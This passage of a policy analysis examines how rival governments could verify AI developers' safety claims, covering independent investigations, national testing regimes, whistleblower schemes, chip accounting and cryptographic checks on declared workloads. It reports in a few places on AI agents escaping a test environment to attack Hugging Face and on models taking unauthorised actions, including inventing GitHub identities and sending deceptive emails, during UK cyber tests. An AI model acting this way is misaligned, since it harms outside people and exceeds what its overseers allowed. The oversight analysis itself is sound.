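METR writes that it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgment calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent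 root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months. Investigators would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address the cause.

Even with these limits, the report is good evidence of what the agents did. But it shows very little about whether OpenAI had been careful, which is what a foreign government would most want to know.

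### From the report to the courts

California's attorney general has taken up that question. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concentrates on matters outside METR's scope. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learnt of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

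These are allegations, which the complaint makes on "information and belief". But a court can compel a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, so the case could produce evidence that METR had no power to demand. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a settlement could keep much of the evidence private.

Five US senators cited the attack in a letter of 3 August that asked the administration how it decides whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

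### National arrangements in 2026

The American system is voluntary on paper. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to CAISI testing about two years earlier. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, added a review aimed at hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials design a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing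 requirement.

In August the White House settled the details with leading companies but didn't publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced some of them together from sources and other press reports. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. The developer's own staff are to have only limited access during the review. That limit would be useful because governance proposals have often neglected what companies do with unreleased models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

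Events in June make the word "voluntary" harder to accept. According to the senators' letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a security concern but didn't disclose what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours of the order. The department lifted the last restrictions eighteen days later, after private negotiations. The senators asked what standards applied, whether outside experts could take part and how a company could appeal.

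This shows a foreign observer that Washington can stop a leading model almost at once, which is more convincing than a promise to do so. But the observer can't tell whether a model that stayed on the market passed a hard test, an easy one or none.

The UK's AISI also tests models by agreement with developers, but it discloses much more to the public, including incidents that embarrass it. Nolan reports that during AISI's cyber tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. A state that relies on government examiners therefore has to vouch for the examiners' security as well as the developers'.

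The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the four authorities compared here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan reports that in June Europe appointed 60 independent experts who can advise on this work. But the Act doesn't cover AI built solely for military or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no power to act on accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

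California relies more on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It also says that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

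SB 813 should help with the supply of outside examiners. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire a verifier. But it makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm, which gives developers some reason to commission one. According to CIO Dive, the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

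| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | What the public can read | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review | Yes, on paper | The executive order, but not the framework | Agreed in August 2026, unpublished on 10 September |
| UK AISI testing | Yes | Findings that AISI chooses to publish | Still testing unreleased models in late 2026 |
| European Commission | No, for models on the EU market | The law, and any decisions the Commission publishes | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
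| California SB 53 | No, if it is a large developer | The developer's framework | In force, with copies in other states |
| California SB 813 | Yes | Criteria for verifiers and their annual reports on methods | Signed on 9 September 2026, criteria due by 2028 |

None of these arrangements lets a foreign government take part in the examination. The European one comes closest, because American companies are examined under European law, but they accept this in exchange for access to a large market, which a rival state may not be able to offer.

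### Staff who can contradict the official account

Examiners see what they are shown or know to ask for, but employees may know about tests that nobody mentioned to the examiners. Suppose 200 people know that a developer has made a false claim, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18%. This conflicts with security, because limiting access to protect a model's weights and secrets also reduces the number of potential witnesses.

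Brundage proposes extending insider reporting across borders. A global system would pay people well for exposing false claims of benignness, for example by revealing that a data centre was built from black-market chips or that a military had dropped a promised human check on lethal decisions. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial fraud. If the system worked, it would rarely have to pay, because potential cheats would expect someone to report them.

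Brundage wants safeguards to stop the reward from encouraging people to hand over trade secrets or dangerous technology, stage a violation and then report it, or spread disinformation. The system also has to protect the people who come forward, which is hardest in military projects. Most governments would treat a citizen who took foreign money to reveal a secret data centre as a spy, so two rival states would have to make such reports legal in advance, perhaps through an agreed international office. Even then, a state that planned to cheat could sign up and still frighten its staff into silence.

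Employees' willingness to speak also depends on how earlier colleagues who spoke were treated. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

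The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three say he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the three also say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

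Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policy and the messages. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an approved examiner. But METR relied on conversations with OpenAI researchers, and whoever is right, the next examiner will learn less if employees think a frank answer could get them fired.

SB 53 protects staff of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't obviously cover staff who speak frankly with a private evaluator. Developers could close much of this gap by agreeing in writing, before an examination starts, what staff may tell the examiners, and by letting an outside body review any punishment connected with the examination. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House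 Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

### Testing without seeing everything

The developer wants to protect its model's weights, and the examiner may want to keep the test secret. A good test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon contains some of that knowledge. Also, a developer that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass.

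OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, ran a pilot with AISI and Anthropic to deal with this. Harack explains that the examination code ran on private data from more than one party, and that the parties could inspect the code first. Each could therefore confirm what the code would do and reveal without handing its data to the others. The code ran on hardware designed to keep data secret even while processing it.

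The pilot demonstrated a procedure but did not establish whether any model was safe. Harack thinks companies and institutes could apply the procedure at scale today, but warns that the current hardware might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The method works best when examiners know their questions in advance. METR went back to OpenAI twice because its early findings raised questions it couldn't answer with the first data, and an agreed program can't respond to its findings by requesting different transcripts.

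Government institutes have also practised testing together. In November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes completed its first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean members. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on whether it kept to the facts in a supplied text and on its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments could run what they thought was the same test, get different scores and suspect each other of cheating. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

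Anyone can download Llama, so the first exercise didn't require a developer to give examiners special access. It is therefore weak evidence that institutes could examine a secret model together, but it suggests an easy way for rivals to start. Although China wasn't a founding member of the network, Chinese and American examiners could run the same tests on published models from both countries without either side revealing anything new.

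### Why should a rival believe a domestic examiner?

A rival mainly worries that the examiner will say whatever its government wants. Suppose an honest examiner would pass 90% of careful laboratories and 20% of careless ones, while a captured examiner would pass them all. If a rival thinks there is an even chance that the examiner is captured, a pass raises its estimate of the chance that the laboratory is careful from 50% to only 61%. If it knew the examiner was honest, a pass would raise that estimate to 82%.

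A report of failure is much more persuasive, since only an honest examiner would make one. On the same figures, it lowers the estimate from 50% to 11%. A domestic examiner can therefore earn some credibility abroad by publishing results that its own government and companies dislike. AISI's account of its own tests going wrong helps, as do METR's critical reviews of Anthropic. But a clever government could let its examiner report a few harmless failures to build a reputation, so the criticism has to be damaging to count for much.

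Joint teams reduce the need for such guesswork. If examiners from both countries watch the same test and sign the same report, neither government can invent the result alone. The two sides would first have to agree on the method, for the reason the Llama exercise revealed, and decide what happens if they disagree about the result. Publishing both opinions seems better than requiring a single verdict, because either side could block a verdict it didn't like. The visiting examiners would still learn things on site that weren't in the report.

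Neutral examiners could limit that exposure. Brundage suggests that they could confirm certain claims without passing on all the evidence. It would be hard to find people who know enough about frontier AI and whom both Washington and Beijing would accept. METR is American, and AISI belongs to a close American ally. A third country could recruit a mixed staff and let each rival veto individual examiners. Both rivals could pay equal shares into a fund they couldn't withdraw from after a bad result. Even then, the examiners' computers would become an attractive target for spies.

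Under reciprocal examination, each state sends its own people to examine the other's laboratories. The examining state doesn't have to trust anyone else's honesty, and each side has a reason to treat visitors well because its own staff will visit next. Brundage suggests sharing information gradually as trust grows, and imagines that militaries might eventually test one another's AI systems directly, though only on stronger foundations than exist today. But this arrangement exposes the most to a rival. The visiting government could also lie about the result, so the host would need its own complete record of what the visitors asked, saw and took away.

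Different claims may need different examiners. Reciprocal teams could test a model's behaviour just by asking it questions, since this reveals little that a paying customer couldn't learn. A neutral team would be better for reading incident logs. A state would probably give access to its model weights only to domestic examiners or to code that both sides had inspected.

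## Account for the chips and data centres

Inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret AI project, and its inspectors then find every declared laboratory in order. The rival should still think the chance is 20%, because a state with a secret project would keep its declared laboratories in order too. And if the declared laboratories really are limiting their AI development, a secret one has more to gain by ignoring those limits.

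The state therefore has to show that it has declared everything that matters. Harack and colleagues look to chips for this because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. A government can hide disks of data and algorithms in a safe, but 10,000 chips need a building, a large supply of electricity and a delivery from one of very few manufacturers.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out an early version of the idea. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, developers would keep records that explained the snapshots, and governments would watch the supply chain so that nobody could build up an untracked stock of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A rival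 needs consent to inspect a data centre, but not to study satellite images and customs data.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and several can train one model together, but the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. Buildings and power lines are still a useful check on the chip count.

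### Drawing up a national declaration

The accounts start at the factory. Manufacturers know how many chips they made, and designers and server companies know who bought them. Outsiders can already estimate some of this. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* works out sales from financial reports and company disclosures. But such estimates are rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count of the world's chips by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 provides.)

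Next, the state would list its facilities, with each site's address, owner, power supply and number of chips of each model. Most of the American list would come from a handful of companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Listing the chips at universities, smaller cloud companies and government laboratories would take more work per chip. For military sites, a state might give only a region and a total number of chips, but its rival would then need some other way to check them.

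An observer can compare the list with satellite images and electricity records. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so 10,000 of them need roughly 14 megawatts. If a site declares 10,000 chips but has cooling and substations for 100 megawatts, its operator would need to explain the difference. The comparison is much worse at catching small lies, because operators often build more capacity than they immediately need, 14 megawatts can go unnoticed in an industrial district, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation to reveal only the broad outline of a state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power.

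A chip can also help prove where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server's message within that time, it can't be more than 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The chip signs its answers with a secret key. Someone who extracts the key can have a computer in a permitted country answer for a chip somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem.

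In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that uses signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in (published in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, that the tool's signed reports work only on newer Nvidia chips, and that CSET says timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is often precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't identify who is renting the chip.

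The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress at the end of November, would go further. It would require manufacturers to include location technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Both measures help the US government track chips abroad, but they give China no evidence about chips in America, where most of them are. Even if they did, China would have to trust an American company's software.

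Inspectors could start visiting sites immediately, since counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaty and adds that inspectors could check the chips for tampering. The cameras matter because a visit shows only what was there that day. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a $120 million order whose size triggered an inspection by Nvidia's own staff, yet Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly sold in China.

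The last step is to see whether the numbers add up. The example below uses invented figures.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| In the country on 1 January | 1,000,000 |
| Made at home during the year | + 100,000 |
| Imported | + 400,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
| Scrapped | − 30,000 |
| **Expected on 31 December** | **1,420,000** |
| Counted at declared sites | 1,390,000 |
| In warehouses or in transit | 18,000 |
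| **Unexplained** | **12,000** |

Each entry needs a second source, because a state that hides chips will also falsify its own records. Imports should match the exporting country's records, and the serial numbers of scrapped chips should never reappear. Such comparisons have already exposed gaps. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. A gap doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. Epoch AI also considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

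### How much computing a gap could hide

With the same 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% use as before, 10,000 chips working for 100 days perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table applies these assumptions to gaps of different sizes, including some of those in Epoch's figures.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 2,894 |
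| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 111,000 (Megaspeed's missing chips) | 2.6 | 26 |
| 660,000 (Epoch's central estimate of chips smuggled to China) | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 (Epoch's correction of April 2026) | 0.3 | 2.9 |

These are worst cases, because they assume all the missing chips work together in one efficient network. Smugglers' customers are scattered, and many bought a few hundred chips at a time, so a government would first have to find and gather the chips. But outside estimates aren't enough, as the last row shows. An error of 5% in the world's total is larger than any gap that an agreement on training runs could allow, so the state has to open its records and buildings.

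### Checking a sample

Inspectors can't examine every declared chip for signs of a forbidden training run, but they don't need to. If a fraction f of the chips took part and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are misused, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. If 0.1% are misused, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total number of chips doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

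For this to work, misuse has to leave a trace on the chip that lasts until the inspector arrives. Ordinary chips keep no such record, which is why Shavit wanted them to save snapshots. Inspectors also have to recognise the trace, preferably without learning the developer's secrets. If they miss half of the misused chips they examine, they need about 600 checks instead of 300.

Inspectors have to choose chips at random from the whole country, and the host mustn't learn which ones in time to move work around. Suppose the misused 1% fill one of 100 equally large data centres. Inspectors who visit five sites and check 60 chips at each also make 300 checks, but they have only a 5% chance of finding the misuse, because they have to visit the one data centre where it happens. Inspectors also can't sample chips that aren't on the list.

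A cheating state would gain very little by trying to hide a run on fewer chips for longer. If it misused 10,000 of a million declared chips (1%), the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. With 1,000 chips (0.1%), it would take 289 days. Inspectors who check 300 chips a month would have roughly a 95% chance of catching either run, because the slower one has a tenth as many chips to find but gives them ten times as long to look.

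The more chips a country has, the harder it is to find misused ones. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which would mean about 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. Finding at least one of 10,000 misused chips with 95% probability would then take about 4,200 random checks in the United States and 600 in China. If negotiators gave both sides the same number of checks, which would look fair, Washington would learn much more about China's chips than Beijing would about American ones.

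### What governments could verify, and how soon

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated which AI agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
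| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Existing hardware is enough for some of these agreements. Regulating what data centres compute would require new monitoring equipment on site and a facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. One forecast is that these could be ready within a few years. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military work. These assumptions make the forecast more robust, but the few years begin only when governments make the effort, so it does not guarantee readiness by 2030.

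Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful about the near term. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the reports address different questions. Inspectors with access can count chips now, while Harack and colleagues' "no" is about verifying what the chips are computing. Scher is an author of both reports, so they aren't independent opinions.

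Their political assumptions differ more. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, without which governments could refuse to admit the inspectors who are meant to substitute for technology. Harack and colleagues place more hope in equipment that would make inspection less intrusive. That seems better for two states that suspect each other of spying, though they would have to wait for the equipment.

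### Chips that the accounts miss

Smuggling is the best-documented gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers got about 530,000 by counting known cases of chips diverted from legal supply chains and scaling up for undetected ones, and about 700,000 from evidence on China's resale market. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both figures depend on guesses about hidden activity. The researchers thought that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion might have been detected. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

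China could declare these chips without admitting to a crime under its own law, since it allows their resale. The chips' owners would be less willing, because a declaration might lead American prosecutors to their suppliers. An agreement could rule out using declared chips as evidence in export cases. The US government would dislike rewarding smugglers, but an honest count of several hundred thousand chips may be more useful to it than a few convictions.

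The accounts also need a starting count of existing chips, and nobody has a reliable one. ChinaTalk estimates the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The width of that range, 3 million, is about twice Epoch's highest figure for smuggling. Chips missed in the first count matter somewhat less over time, because old chips fail and newer ones outperform them.

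ChinaTalk's total includes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet. If each state declares only the chips on its own territory, a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia will appear only in Malaysia's accounts, if it appears at all. Either the host country has to join the agreement, or cloud companies have to report who rents large numbers of chips.

Small sites raise a different problem because they could be combined for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as the size of such a site. Twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips, which could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days if the connections between sites were good enough. Each would be half the size of the site that outsiders could detect according to *How to Catch a GPU*. However, twenty sites are harder to keep secret than one. If a rival had an independent 10% chance of finding each,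 it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be much lower if a single trick, such as false electricity records, concealed them all.

Nvidia's sales records and location software don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. So far these chips are a small part of world supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

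But a small share of the world's chip supply could be enough for a secret project. Of every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, 4% would be 400,000, enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the fabrication plants so that every chip is recorded when it is made. China would then have to admit foreign inspectors to its chip industry, which American export controls are meant to hold back.

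### When the same model needs fewer chips

Even perfect accounts become less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. Ten thousand hidden chips would need 289 days to train it today, but only 11 days in three years. To keep the training time at 289 days, inspectors would have to account for all but about 370 chips in a country that may have millions.

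Governments could lower the threshold for declaring a training run, but each reduction brings in more universities and small companies and requires a more exact count of chips. MIRI notes that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to revise what counts as an AI chip. A revised definition could include gaming computers, which nobody has a plausible plan for inspecting. A limit on training runs may also miss abilities a model gains later through fine-tuning or longer reasoning, and Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may have to cover those stages too.

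How serious this is depends on what the observer fears. A rival that worries about falling behind can tolerate some small hidden training runs if the agreement lets its own laboratories keep working, because they also benefit from better algorithms. A few hundred secret chips would produce a model far behind the best, but this would not reassure a government worried about biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one is just as dangerous when it is three years out of date.

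## Check declared computing without exposing secrets

A count of chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it uses the chips for. Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips in a data centre, and its operator declares that it uses them only to answer users' questions with a model, M. The same chips could be training M's successor. The operator could prove this isn't happening by handing over its code, model weights and users' messages, but these are what a rival's spies want most. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a declared workload (the job the chips are running) while revealing little beyond whether the declaration is true.

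### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into four questions. Did the declared jobs run as the operator described? Did the models, data and code in those jobs meet the rules? Did known data centres run anything else? Do hidden data centres exist? They describe six layers of checks, and think that a full version of any one layer could answer all four questions.

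| Layer | How it works | What the observer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of what they run | The chips' designers and factories, and that nobody has tampered with the chips since |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between machines | The taps, and that no data takes another route |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power or current, and trusted machines rerun some of the work | The meters, the trusted machines and the theory linking power to computing |
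| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | That enough people know about a violation and dare to report it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | That staff can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | The observer's own agencies |

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need no new technology, and they benefit from the large number of people who work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. That advantage will shrink as AI takes over more of the work. The technical layers need much more preparation, and Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems.

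Using several layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Taps and sensors both depend on inspectors controlling what enters and leaves the building, so one lapse in physical security could defeat both.

### Let the chip sign for its work

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running. The chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its system software is a version the manufacturer has approved, and blocks anything else. The approved software can then compute a hash of the model's weights, which is a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes and can't be used to recover the weights. The chip then uses its secret key to sign a statement that the model with this hash produced a particular answer. An observer checks the signature and compares the hash with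 the hash of the model that the examiners tested.

OpenMined's pilot with AISI and Anthropic used similar hardware for a technique called confidential computing. Each party encrypts its data so that only the agreed program, running on a specific chip, can read it. The chip then signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", an examiner can run secret test questions on a secret model and learn almost nothing else about it.

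An attestation for one job doesn't show that the chip did nothing else, because an operator could withhold attestations for jobs it wanted to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent form of secure boot that makes the chip record every job. The software would also have to recognise deliberately scrambled models and data, which is still an unsolved problem.

The observer also has to trust a chip that its rival owns and may have made, which is an even harder problem. Security features in chips have a poor record, even against attackers with tiny budgets. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon once a chip leaves the factory. Baker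 and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That seems sensible, but inspectors would have to keep visiting the chips.

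### Fingerprint the traffic

An observer who doesn't trust the chips in a data centre can monitor the traffic entering and leaving it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sets out a design for a gateway that all this traffic must pass through. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the observer, while the operator keeps the original data. The observer can later pick any hash and challenge the operator to show what produced it.

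Each side has reason to distrust such a device, because the operator could smuggle out the results of secret work and the observer's equipment could leak the operator's secrets. The design therefore lets each side supply some of the parts and watch the other's. Optical splitters, which are pieces of glass with no software, copy the light in a fibre onto a second path. The operator can use one to confirm that only hashes reach the observer. Where network traffic needs random numbers, each side locks in a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines them, so neither side can use the choice to send a message. The design does not need a processor that both the US and Chinese governments trust, which nobody knows how to make.

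The storage would be affordable. For 100,000 chips, on deliberately wasteful assumptions, the observer would keep about 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of text. Hard drives for the text would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

### One job, from declaration to recomputed sample

Suppose a user asks model M to summarise a contract. The steps below combine the gateway with the record-keeping that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends.

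1. Before any work starts, the operator gives the observer a hash of M's weights and a list of the chips and software it will use.
2. The chips write an answer of 120 tokens while handling other users' questions in the same batch. The operator logs the question, the answer and the number of questions in the batch at each step.
3. The answer leaves the building as 120 packets of data. The gateway hashes packets in groups of 150, so this hash also covers the first 30 packets of another user's answer.
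4. The observer stores the hash and notes the time. The operator can no longer change its account of those packets, because a different account would produce a different hash.
5. Weeks later, the observer picks this hash at random.
6. The operator sends both questions and the logs to a sealed room. Machines there load the weights, confirm that their hash is the one the operator registered for M, and run both questions again.
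7. The machines rebuild the 150 packets, hash them and report only whether the two hashes match.

The sealed room also has to satisfy both sides. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the observer supplies and guards the machines, while the operator controls the exits and everything that leaves the room. Hashes can also reveal secrets if each covers too little text. An observer could hash every likely phrase of three or four words until one matched, so each hash should cover at least about ten tokens.

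### Make the rerun match exactly

Step 7 fails if rerunning the same question gives slightly different numbers, which often appears to happen. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many questions are processed together. Auditors have therefore settled for approximate matches, which leave some room for undetected cheating.

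Cankaya found that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the auditor knows enough about the original run. The operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs on ordinary software gave results identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

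Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. It exactly reproduced the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matching all 71 million numbers compared in one test. The observer can therefore check the rival's work without buying or trusting the rival's chips.

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a large model would take about 30 server processors, including a rough tenfold allowance for the extra computing needed to imitate the chips. If the operator misreported 0.1% of its answers at random, the observer would have a 96% chance of catching it. But the 3,200 answers come from 50 batches of 64. If the operator misreported whole batches, the observer would in effect be making only 50 checks, and the chance of catching it would fall to about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take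 around 3,000 batches a day and 1,800 processors, which a government could easily afford.

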